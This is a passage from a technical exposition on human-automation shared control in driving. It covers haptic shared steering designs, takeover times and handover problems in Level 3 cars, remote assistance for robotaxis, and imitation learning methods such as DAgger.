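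The claim that authority can shift smoothly rests on $K$, which can take any value between manual steering and full automation. Designers in one tradition compare this to riding a horse, where the rider loosens the reins to let the horse choose the path and tightens them to take control. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* applies the comparison to steering at several levels of sharing, and *The Haptic Link Enabling Driver-Automation Teaming* proposes a controller that lets the driver intervene without fully deactivating the automation.

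For lane changes, Abbink's group built a system that switched to a path in the next lane when the surroundings allowed it and the driver pushed hard enough on the steering wheel. It felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the turn signal reduced the force needed. Drivers who forgot to signal could still change lanes, which is useful because many drivers are probably like the police instructor who rarely signals for cyclists.

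In an emergency, when an object appears directly ahead, the system lowers the stiffness $K$ around the steering angle that leads into the object, and may make $K$ negative. The motor then pushes the wheel away from that angle, and the driver can keep steering at the object only if $K_h + K$ stays above zero, which takes deliberate effort. The driver chooses whether to go left or right, and the motor helps in that direction. In a simulator, this reduced both crashes and the force that drivers used.

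The drawback is that changing the stiffness alters the effect of a correction the driver is already making. Suppose a driver holds the wheel at 0.25 radians against a stiffness of 4 newton metres per radian, which takes 1 newton metre. If the stiffness rises to 8 because the car is near the line, the same push holds the wheel at only 0.125 radians. According to Zwaan, an early version whose stiffness rose with distance from the machine's path made performance worse because it increased such conflicts between driver and machine.

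The claim that the human can always prevail is true in a narrow sense if the motor is weaker than the driver. But the driver still has to notice the disagreement and keep pushing until it ends, perhaps with only one hand on the wheel. For example, a driver who prefers to stay slightly left of the machine's path could have to push for the whole journey. Giving way is easier, and a driver who does so often enough may come to rely on the machine.

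Abbink and colleagues expect a shared wheel to help drivers keep their skills and catch the automation's errors, but they say nobody had yet shown that it does. They list trust, dependence and loss of skill as open questions. Most experiments had compared support with manual driving instead of with other automation, and many were designed on the assumption that the automation was perfect.

### When the support stops

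One way to limit reliance is to help only when the driver has drifted too far. In a driving-simulator experiment, 32 people each drove the same road five times at a fixed 100 kilometres per hour. One drive had no support, one had continuous guidance towards the lane centre, and one had continuous guidance twice as strong. In another, the wheel pushed back only when the car was heading for a point more than half a metre from the centre. The remaining drive used the same half-metre threshold, but support, once triggered, continued until the car was nearly central again.

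Near the end of each drive, the support shut down without warning just before a bend. The table compares the largest distance from the lane centre in that bend and in an identical earlier bend, averaged over the drivers.

| Support | Earlier bend, support available | Bend after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only outside the band | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Outside the band, then back to the centre | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
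| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Drivers with the strongest support steered best while it was on and worst when it stopped. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide reaches the line when it is 0.9 metres off centre, so the average driver stayed inside even after losing the strongest support. But the drivers varied widely, and one who drifted one standard deviation more than average would have gone slightly over the line. They had also been told that the support might shut down, which a driver on an ordinary commute would not expect.

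The error was short-lived. With the strongest guidance, the car's closest approach to leaving the lane after the shutdown was 3.7 seconds away, while unaided drivers on the same bend stayed at least 5.2 seconds away on average. The closest approach in normal unaided driving was 2.4 seconds, but that figure covers more than six minutes of driving and the 3.7-second figure covers about 14 seconds. A longer drive gives more chances for a close approach, so the 2.4-second figure is weak evidence that after-effects matter less than the protection drivers lose without support.

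Under continuous guidance, drivers who applied more torque just before the shutdown tended to go further towards the inside of the bend in the next three seconds. Some of them may have been pushing against the motor when it shut off, but the same correlation would appear if drivers who had been letting the motor steer then ran wide.

Drivers had a good reason to let the strongest guidance steer, because with hands off the wheel it would have kept the car an average of 0.16 metres from the centre, closer than the 0.23 metres they managed by themselves. Some drivers resisted the guidance, and others almost let go of the wheel.

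The band avoided measurable after-effects, but the car wandered more within the lane, and drivers found the simpler band less satisfying than normal continuous guidance. Zwaan reports that they disliked its on-off behaviour because it was hard to predict, and that the steering could oscillate around the threshold. Most also could not tell when the support had shut down, whereas drivers with continuous guidance usually noticed. The experiment therefore supports both Abbink and colleagues' claim that constant force keeps drivers informed and the objection that drivers come to depend on it.

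### The Four-Design-Choice Architecture

A simple spring or error-correcting controller applies no force until the wheel or the car departs from the machine's path, so a driver entering a bend gets no help until there is an error. Strengthening the controller makes it more helpful but also harder to overrule, because the same setting determines both help and resistance.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology separated these functions in the Four-Design-Choice Architecture. In Zwaan's version, once the wheel is held at a steady angle, the controller's torque is

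$$\tau = \lambda K_w\,\theta_{\text{path}} + (K_y\,\Delta y + K_\psi\,\Delta\psi) + K(\theta_c - \theta)$$

The design choices are these:

- **The reference path** determines $\theta_{\text{path}}$, the steering angle for driving the road as a person would. Drivers usually cut bends a little, so the path does too.
- **The level of haptic support**, $\lambda$, is the share of the steering torque for that path that the motor applies in advance, without waiting for an error. The wheel's ordinary stiffness is $K_w$.
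- **The strength of haptic feedback** consists of $K_y$ and $K_\psi$, which set how strongly the motor corrects the car's sideways error $\Delta y$ and heading error $\Delta\psi$.
- **The level of haptic authority**, $K$, is the stiffness of the spring around the controller's preferred angle $\theta_c$.

When the car is on the path and the wheel is at the preferred angle, the last two terms are zero. The driver then supplies only the torque that the motor does not, which was 20% of the total at Zwaan's setting of $\lambda = 0.8$. The level of support determines how driver and machine divide the work when they agree, and the level of authority determines how much the machine influences the steering when they disagree. A designer can therefore combine strong help in bends with a soft spring.

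To compare designs, researchers need a measure of conflict. Zwaan counts a conflict whenever the driver's torque and the controller's have opposite signs, and records how long conflicts last and how large they are. The time spent in conflict can be misleading. Zwaan's drivers were in conflict about 68% of the time on straight roads, where any move away from the exact centre counted, and less than 1% of the time in narrow bends. A low score can also mean that the driver has left all the steering to the controller, rather than that the two agree.

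In *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) compared the new architecture with its predecessor in a simulator. The new one reduced the frequency of conflicts by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's torque by a factor of 3.2. The researchers attribute most of the reduction in conflicts to the support given in advance and to a path that matched how drivers intended to enter bends.

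Designers must also decide whose path the machine should follow. In *Reducing conflicts in haptic shared control during curve negotiation*, Scholtens recorded how 16 drivers drove in a two-day experiment, then built a path for each driver and an average path for all of them. Both versions reduced conflict compared with a conventional controller that followed the centre line. Drivers rated only the individual version as more satisfactory and useful than the conventional one, but its scores were only marginally higher than those of the average version. A carmaker could probably get most of the benefit from a path that suits the average driver, at least in bends. Neither path would help with a cyclist the system hasn't detected.

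Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, varied the level of support up to 1, where the motor applies all the torque needed for the path. Acceptance rose with support up to that level, with torque conflict down 70% and steering effort down 81%. These percentages don't show that the 2026 design is better than the 2018 one, because Huijsing and colleagues changed a setting within one architecture, while Scholtens and colleagues compared two architectures.

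Zwaan had kept $\lambda$ below 1 so that drivers would stay actively engaged. At full support, the car follows the road by itself unless something disturbs it, and the driver's main task is to keep watching. Huijsing and colleagues' result shows that drivers like this, but the 81% fall in steering effort also measures how much of the steering they have handed over. If the motor stopped in a bend, a driver supplying 20% of the torque would have to supply five times as much, and one supplying almost nothing would have to start steering. Drivers' preferences while the support works may therefore be a poor guide to what is safe when it fails.

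### More authority near the line

Zwaan tested whether a controller could stay soft in ordinary driving and stiffen only when the car was in danger of leaving the lane. The measure of danger was $t$, the time in seconds until the car would cross the line if it continued as it was going, allowing for some variation in steering. Above two seconds, the wheel had its lowest stiffness $K_{\min}$. Below that,

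$$K = K_{\min} + K_{\text{add}}\left[1 + \cos\left(\frac{\pi(t+2)}{4}\right)\right]$$

With Zwaan's values, the stiffness is 1.6 times its minimum when the car is one second from the line and three times its minimum at the line. It stays at that level if the car crosses, because the driver may be leaving the lane for a reason the system doesn't recognize. A second version added stiffness only when the driver steered towards the nearby line.

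Fourteen people drove with both adaptive versions, with fixed low and fixed high stiffness, and without support, on lanes 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide. Both adaptive versions produced smaller conflicts than the fixed high stiffness on straights and in wide bends. All four controllers gave better safety margins than driving without support.

Adaptive authority had less advantage over the fixed low stiffness. Conflicts were about as small with the soft wheel, and safety margins were similar everywhere except in narrow bends, where the first adaptive version did better. Drivers made fewer steering reversals with the adaptive versions on narrow roads. But they reported no difference in workload or acceptance between the four controllers, although Zwaan claims in the abstract that the adaptive ones lowered workload. With only 14 drivers, the study could have missed a modest advantage. On this evidence,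 a designer who wants few conflicts should first try a softer spring, and add adaptive stiffness only if the soft one gives too little help near the line.

### Signals in the grip

Torque that signals a planned turn to the driver also steers the car slightly, so the driver learns of the turn only once it has begun. In October 2026, Pravda.ru's *Pneumatic steering wheel uses air pressure to negotiate control with autonomous systems* described a wheel from the University of Michigan and Toyota Research Institute that signals the driver without steering the car. The wheel has air chambers at the ten o'clock and two o'clock positions. Before the car turns left or right, the chamber on that side inflates under the driver's hand. The driver can object by pressing the chamber flat, and the system can respond with pulses of air if it still plans to turn.

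A single air chamber can send and receive signals through touch because the pressure that pushes on the skin also changes when the skin pushes back. *A Wearable Pneumatic Device for Continuous, Closed-Loop, Bidirectional Tactile Interaction* (2026) uses this principle in textile pouches that apply and measure force. It also reports that the pressure is hard to hold steady without feedback, because air compresses, and that the usual compressors and valves are bulky.

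Pravda.ru reports that in simulator trials with sudden obstacles and complex turns, drivers spent less time fighting the steering, braked hard less often, felt less strain, and regained trust sooner after the system made an error. The article gives no figures or number of participants, so it is weak evidence even about simulator driving. A separate experiment with 30 people provides some support for the general idea. Adding a shape-changing grip to ordinary haptic shared control improved the joint performance of human and automation in a task that gave them competing goals.

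The air chambers let a driver object without steering, which could prevent some of the struggles over the wheel that end in a sudden release. Designers still need a rule for whether the car turns when the driver presses a chamber flat and the system pulses back. The article also mentions a risk of over-reliance, since drivers may assume the system's intended actions are right because the wheel communicates them well. Some tactile wheels communicate only one way, from the system to the driver. In *Using a Pneumatic Tactile Steering Wheel to Enhance the Multi-Modal Takeover Request*, Shangguan, Liu and colleagues fitted air cells to a gaming wheel to deliver warnings.

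### From the simulator to the road

The balance of torques applies in any car, real or simulated. A driver pushing against a 2 newton metre spring will apply 2 newton metres too much when the spring disappears. If two controllers differ in the same simulator, the difference will probably be in the same direction in real cars, but there is less reason to expect the percentages to be the same.

Zwaan's simulator had a fixed base, so drivers saw the car swerve but did not feel it move. On a road, they would feel bumps and tyre forces through the wheel, which could mask a guiding torque of a few tenths of a newton metre. The controllers followed a path prepared in advance, so they did not have to cope with camera errors caused by faded markings. The drivers were all current or former students of one university, with an average age of 26.

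The speed was usually fixed as well, at 86 kilometres per hour in Zwaan's experiment and 100 in the one with the shutdown. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses a harder task, in which drivers repeatedly overtake in the opposite lane despite oncoming traffic. It compares manual, shared and traded control, and asks drivers whether they felt in control and whether the car understood their intentions. But the speed is again fixed, at 50 kilometres per hour, and the pedals do nothing. A real driver who disagreed with the steering could brake, which might reduce the conflict or, in some cars, switch off part of the assistance.

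Reliance is the hardest thing to study this way, because it develops over months. Each of Zwaan's drives lasted about five minutes, and the 32 people in the shutdown experiment spent 37 minutes driving in total. Cars already on sale could provide longer records. Some Level 2 cars share steering with the driver, which the industry calls cooperative steering. The AutoSens conference session *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2026) names it among the design factors that can influence drivers' behaviour. A carmaker could record whether drivers push against the system less after a year than in their first week. If they did, the carmaker would also need to record what they did in the seconds after the support switched off, to tell whether they had come to agree with the system or had stopped steering.

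## Taking over from automated driving

A driver who shares the wheel with a motor is already steering when the support stops. At Level 3, where the system does all the driving under set conditions, the driver may be typing an email. To take over, the driver must then look up, work out what the traffic is doing, get both hands on the wheel and recover a feel for the car.

Either the car or the driver can start a takeover. In a requested takeover, the car sounds an alarm or vibrates the seat because it is nearing a limit, such as the end of the approved road or a stretch without lane markings. In a driver-started takeover, the driver grips the wheel without being asked, usually while already watching the road. The main risk is then in how the system releases control, which depends on its override rules. In Level 2 driving, if the system misses a stationary lorry, it makes no request, and the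 driver has to start the takeover at a moment they did not choose.

A planned handover depends on the driver noticing the request, understanding the scene, acting in time, and steering as well as before. Researchers have tested whether drivers act in time far more often than the other conditions, because it is the easiest to measure.

### Time to the first action

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. In that time, a car travels about 98 metres at 130 km/h and about 45 metres at 60 km/h.

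Nobody is driving for those 98 metres if the automation has failed outright, but after a proper Level 3 takeover request the system should still be in control. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026), says that a Level 3 car that reaches its limits must keep driving itself for the length of a football field, at least six seconds and probably much longer. A car that covers a field of about 100 metres in six seconds is travelling at 60 km/h. At 130 km/h, it would cover 217 metres in that time.

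These studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Many used a threshold of 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel, which a driver can reach well before the car is under steady control. Nearly all took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. The averages exclude drivers who never responded, so the true figures are somewhat worse.

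Zhang and colleagues also collected experiments that changed one condition at a time. The table gives the average change in takeover time.

| Comparison | Change | Studies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
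| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the system can no longer handle the situation or the car would hit something. Drivers with longer budgets take over more slowly, largely because they use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design target.

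These effects also combine. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to the logarithm of takeover time, so each condition multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed amount. For an urgent Level 3 takeover by a driver doing a visual task, their coefficients give

$$T = 2.15\, e^{\,0.23H + 0.18R + 0.21S}$$

where $H$ is 1 if the driver is holding a device, $R$ is 1 if other road users affect the decision, and $S$ is 1 if the request makes no sound. Each is otherwise zero. With all three, $T$ is 4.0 seconds, or 145 metres at 130 km/h. In this model a handheld device adds only about 0.6 seconds to the baseline, less than half the figure in the table, so the size of that effect is uncertain even though every method found it.

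Phones also make it hard to tell what causes the delay, because they occupy the eyes and a hand at once. In the pooled studies, visual tasks usually involved the hands too. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, tries to separate the causes by classifying tasks as visual, auditory, motoric and mental. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back into position takes longer than perceiving and processing the takeover request. If so, a mounted screen would be safer than a handheld phone showing the same film.

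An average response time is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Suppose two groups both average 2.7 seconds, with the skewed (log-normal) spread common in response times. About 0.2% of drivers need more than seven seconds if the standard deviation is 1 second, and 1.8% do if it is 1.5 seconds. Neither distribution covers drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to derive a safe time budget from their data.

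### Noticing the request and understanding the scene

Sound and vibration work better than a visual signal, which suggests that drivers often miss a dashboard light or do not see it as urgent. Takeover requests that drivers can hear or feel largely solve this problem for people who are awake. There is less evidence that they work for people with their eyes closed, and they cannot help when the system has not detected its own failure.

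Comparing average takeover times across studies can easily mislead. In experiments that tested both conditions, a takeover request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across all the studies, however, the average was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). This is probably because most of the experiments without a request involved Level 2 automation, in which drivers were supposed to be watching the road anyway.

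Takeover time is an even weaker measure of whether drivers understood what they saw. The extra half second that other traffic adds is consistent with drivers looking around before acting. But drivers took over faster on average when they had to choose between braking and steering (2.66 seconds) than when they only had to keep the car straight (3.43 seconds). The harder decisions were faster because researchers mostly staged them as emergencies, in which drivers act fast.

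Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers with short time budgets or heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered too sharply. A driver who yanks the wheel after 1.5 seconds has a better takeover time than one who checks the mirror, sees a motorcycle alongside and brakes after three seconds. To tell these responses apart, researchers need other measurements, such as the closest approach to a collision and the peak sideways acceleration.

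### Steering a car that has changed

The last premise, that people steer as well as before, can fail even if the driver is alert and has plenty of time. Take a neutral-steering car, one whose tendency to run wide or tighten its turn does not change with speed. For a small steering-wheel angle $\theta$ in radians, its sideways acceleration in a steady turn is

$$a = \frac{v^2\,\theta}{nL}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $L$ is the distance between the axles, and $n$ is the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. Because speed enters as a square, the same wheel angle gives four times the sideways acceleration at 100 km/h as at 50.

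In a car with a steering ratio of 15 and 2.8 metres between the axles, turning the steering wheel 10 degrees produces a sideways acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared at 50 km/h and 3.2 at 100 km/h. Holding the wheel there for one second moves the car sideways by about 0.4 metres at the lower speed and 1.6 metres at the higher. The car in the earlier lane examples has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so a turn of the wheel that makes a modest adjustment at 50 km/h would take it over the line at 100 km/h.

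A driver who hands over control in a slow queue and gets it back on a clear motorway has not adjusted to the higher speed along the way, as they would have if they had accelerated from 50 to 100 themselves.

Most production cars understeer, meaning they need more steering as speed rises. Understeer divides the acceleration by $1 + (v/v_c)^2$, where $v_c$ depends on the car. If $v_c$ is 100 km/h, the fourfold increase shrinks to a factor of 2.5. Understeer also makes a growing oscillation less likely. If a driver with a 0.3-second delay steered at 100 km/h with habits suited to 50, the crossover frequency in a neutral car would double from 3 to 6 radians per second, which exceeds the delay limit. In the understeering car it would rise only to 3.75, so the car would sway and then settle. The driver is therefore more likely to make a first pull that is too large than to cause a growing oscillation.

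Russell, Harbott and colleagues, in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested this in a real car. According to R&D World's *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior* (2016), 22 drivers drove on a test track. Between periods of manual driving, the researchers changed the steering ratio, which alters how much the car responds to the wheel, as a change of speed would. Drivers then had to change lanes.

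Their steering differed markedly from before, even though they knew about the change. Harbott told Electronic Specifier, in *Human steering behaviour in autonomous cars*, that performance suffered even when drivers could plan how to compensate. The car then took them back to the start, the researchers restored the original steering, and the drivers did the course six more times. Those who had driven with the altered ratio now turned the wheel too little for the lane change and had to adjust again. This suggests that the altered steering had been more sensitive and they had learned to use smaller movements.

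Nisky, another of the researchers, attributes the result to two kinds of learning. A person can know that the steering has changed, but the habits that set the size of each arm movement adjust only through experience. A dashboard message saying "steering is now more sensitive" would therefore help less than a few seconds of steering.

No one went off the course, according to IOL's *Retaking control of autonomous cars is tricky*. The experiment tested 22 people on one manoeuvre with one kind of change, so it shows that relearning happens but not how often it would cause a crash. On Stanford Bio-X's page about the study, Harbott calls it the "tip of an iceberg" and says each handover method needs its own detailed research. In traffic, drivers get no practice runs, and the first lane change after a takeover may be the one they need to avoid an obstacle.

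### Ways to ease the handover

Drivers who are warned earlier take over more slowly but still have more time to spare. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers given three seconds took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers given seven took over after 3.04, leaving about 1.9 and 4.0 seconds to spare. Other reviewers considered less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, while ten seconds seemed adequate.

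The difficulty is knowing ten seconds ahead that a handover will be necessary. At 130 km/h the car travels 361 metres in that time. A map can give enough warning of a motorway exit, but the sensors have to detect fallen cargo from that distance. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared during the ten seconds would also help, because it shortens the distance travelled to 261 metres and makes the steering less sensitive by the time the driver takes over.

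Having taken over once before gave the second-largest reduction in takeover time in the table, and Zhang and colleagues suggest preparing and training drivers instead of inventing new kinds of alarm. But most of these drivers took over again within the same experiment, whereas a buyer who practises in the showroom may not face a real request for months.

Transferring torque gradually avoids a sudden release. In the earlier example of a driver pushing hard against a spring-like motor, the wheel moved another 14 degrees when the motor cut out. If the motor's stiffness instead fades to zero over two seconds, the wheel moves about one degree in the first 0.3 seconds, so the driver has time to ease off.

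However, the motor still resists the driver during those two seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers 72 metres. The fade also changes the steering while the driver is relearning it, since by the end the same push turns the wheel twice as far as at the start. Russell and colleagues' result makes that a real drawback. A slow fade therefore suits a planned handover on a straight road better than a swerve. The simulator experiment in which steering support stopped before a bend showed that an abrupt loss can go badly wrong. To show that fading is better, researchers would have to test the same drivers with both gradual and abrupt release and compare the car's path.

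Temporary damping makes the motor resist fast wheel movements for a few seconds after the takeover, with a torque of $-B\dot\theta$, where $\dot\theta$ is the speed of the wheel. This softens a violent first pull. With $B$ at 2 newton metre seconds per radian and an arm stiffness of 8 newton metres per radian, as in that example, the wheel takes 0.25 seconds to get 63% of the way to where the driver is aiming. This also adds lag to the steering loop. For a driver with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, it would cut the phase margin from 38 degrees to 14 unless the driver steered less firmly or stiffened their arms. Damping meant to prevent over-correction could therefore make the car more likely to weave, so it needs testing over several swings, including the moment it switches off.

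The most robust remedy is a car that can stop safely when nobody responds. It is the only remedy that works for a sleeping driver, but it demands a lot of the system. If the car waits ten seconds at 130 km/h and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 361 metres before braking and 163 metres while braking. The system must therefore steer for more than half a kilometre after issuing a warning that it is near its limits, possibly with a faulty part. A stop in a live lane also still exposes the passengers to traffic from behind.

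A car that can always reach a safe state without help is close to Level 4, and the human's takeover becomes a way to continue the journey instead of a safety measure. This weakens the case for Level 3, and Walker Smith suggests that the industry might do better to go straight to Level 4. The counterargument is that a useful Level 4 car also has to handle many situations in which stopping would be safe but frustrating, and a person in the seat can resolve those easily.

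### Why BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrew Level 3

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 let drivers look away from the road at up to 60 km/h. According to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), it did not work in construction zones, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C, and it cost €5,110 in Germany. BMW's newer hands-free Level 2 system costs €1,450 in the iX3. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said demand for Level 3 was not yet high enough to be profitable. In November, Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported that BMW still cited weak demand but had not stopped development.

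Mercedes-Benz had a similar problem. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, as Jacobs describes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Owners paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). WardsAuto adds that Level 3 systems still need approval state by state in the US. Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, has since conceded that the system came too early, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

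Level 3 systems are expensive partly because of the handover. The driver is allowed to look away, so the car has to keep working after a fault at least until the driver is ready to take over. WardsAuto reports that upgrading Mercedes's new Level 2 system to Level 3 would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. The manufacturer's liability also means more testing and documentation, according to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*. A McKinsey survey cited in TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) puts the cost of developing a motorway Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, about double that of Level 2 systems that can work even on city streets.

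The low speed limits made takeovers easier, since a car at 60 km/h covers less than half the distance it would at 130 km/h while the driver reacts. They also confined the product to traffic jams. A system that works only in narrow conditions hands back control often, and S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons these systems disappointed customers. A driver who has just started a film has to stop watching and take over when traffic speeds up or it starts to rain.

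The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that drivers cannot take over safely. Neither company gave accidents as its reason. TimesLIVE reports that some executives and experts consider handing control back and forth unworkable or unsafe, but that Ford, General Motors and Honda still plan Level 3 cars. Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h, where the handover would be much harder.

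The takeover problem remains if manufacturers sell Level 2 systems instead. In Zhang and colleagues' model, Level 2 drivers respond in 1.62 seconds instead of 2.15, but if the system fails to detect a hazard, nothing else responds to it during those 1.62 seconds. BMW's iX3 uses a cabin camera to check attention, and after stopping at a red light it will not set off again if the driver is not watching the road. This helps with the first premise, noticing, but does little for a driver who is looking ahead but has not steered for an hour.

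### Help from outside the car

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over, so when it gets stuck, it may need a remote driver or a remote assistant. Communication delay is a strong reason to prefer the assistant, who only gives advice.

Suppose a driver with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second moves to a remote desk, where transmitting video and steering commands adds 0.25 seconds. The total delay of 0.55 seconds exceeds the stability limit. To recover the original margin, the driver would have to reduce the crossover frequency to about 1.6 radians per second, which nearly doubles the typical steering error. Driving at roughly half the speed has much the same effect on the loop, so remote steering is most practical at very low speeds. A varying delay is worse than a constant one because the driver cannot settle on a suitable gain.

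Advice stays outside the steering loop. If a helper confirms that the car may pass a stalled lorry, a quarter-second delay makes the car wait that much longer, and if the message never arrives, the car stays where it is. The advice can still be out of date, for example if a pedestrian steps out after the helper's last image, so the car has to check it against its own sensors before moving. As a result, a helper may be unable to overrule a car that has wrongly detected an obstacle.

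Remote helpers face the same problems in a handover as drivers do. They join a scene they have not been watching, through cameras that may miss what a person in the seat could see or hear. They have more time if the car has stopped somewhere safe, but not if it is blocking a fire engine.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that its remote staff give the cars guidance but do not drive them. Two months earlier, it had disclosed a weakness of this arrangement after a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out. Its cars sometimes send requests for confirmation at junctions where the lights are out, and they sent so many at once that some replies came late and stationary cars added to the congestion.

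Staffing for an average day makes such a backlog likely. Suppose one helper serves 40 cars, each needing an average of 30 seconds of help once an hour. The helper is busy a third of the time, and if requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait is about 15 seconds. If a power cut causes all 40 cars to request help in the same minute, the last one waits nearly 20 minutes. An operator's ratio of cars to helpers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rate of requests and the longest waits. Cars also need a safe place to wait as much as a fast connection.

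## Corrections as training data

When a remote helper guides a car through a junction or a driver pulls on the wheel, the correction affects only that car on that occasion. It can improve later driving only if engineers use it to train the policy.

A recorded correction shows what the machine was doing, what the person did instead, and when the change happened, but not why the person made it. Training on the correction therefore requires an assumption about the reason.

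### Why copying good driving is not enough

In behaviour cloning, a policy learns only by copying recordings of a good driver. A good driver rarely lets the car drift towards the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. A small steering error puts the car in a situation that the recordings cover less well, which makes another error more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose the policy differs from the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert meets, and each of $T$ decisions costs between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

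$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the policy would make $T\varepsilon = 1$ mistake on average if errors had no effect on later situations. But the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, which allows the policy to fail at every decision.

Most tasks are kinder than the worst case. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes is

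$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula fits a learner that has to keep repeating its last output. The learner makes a mistake once in 100 steps, then keeps copying the wrong output until its next mistake.

| Decisions | Mistakes if errors don't carry over | Mistakes in the copying example | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
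| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into. They call the method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert does the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task, usually badly, and the recording captures the situations it reaches.
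3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

In early rounds, the expert can also control the machine part of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

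With enough rounds, some policy in the series satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

plus a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road an expert can undo a steering error within a few steps. If $u$ is 1, the term $uT\varepsilon$ in the example equals 1, and if $u$ is 5 it equals 5. On a cliff road a single error may ruin the rest of the drive, in which case $u$ approaches $T$ and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation.

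The two bounds also define $\varepsilon$ over different situations. For plain imitation it is the error rate on the expert's own drives, and for DAgger it is the error rate across the situations the learners reached. Those situations are more varied, so a policy with an error rate of 0.01 on the expert's drives may have a higher one across them.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Plain imitation didn't improve with more laps from the human expert, because most of the laps were alike and none included recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of data per round. After 5 rounds its policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance away, so the data had no examples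 of what to do right beside an obstacle.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between the two approaches is smaller than these bounds suggest. They ask how many recorded runs a policy needs, instead of fixing $\varepsilon$ in advance, and they train with log loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to $T$, and interactive methods can't improve on that without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitation did not get relatively worse as tasks got longer.

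Foster and colleagues' result requires that some version of the policy could match the expert exactly. That condition fails when the expert is a driver who sees further than the cameras or hears a siren. They accept that plain imitation is probably unstable in practice, and that interaction probably helps, for reasons the theory describes too coarsely. Their objection weakens the claim that errors must grow with the square of the task's length, but the kart still needed examples of recovery.

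### Who decides when to step in

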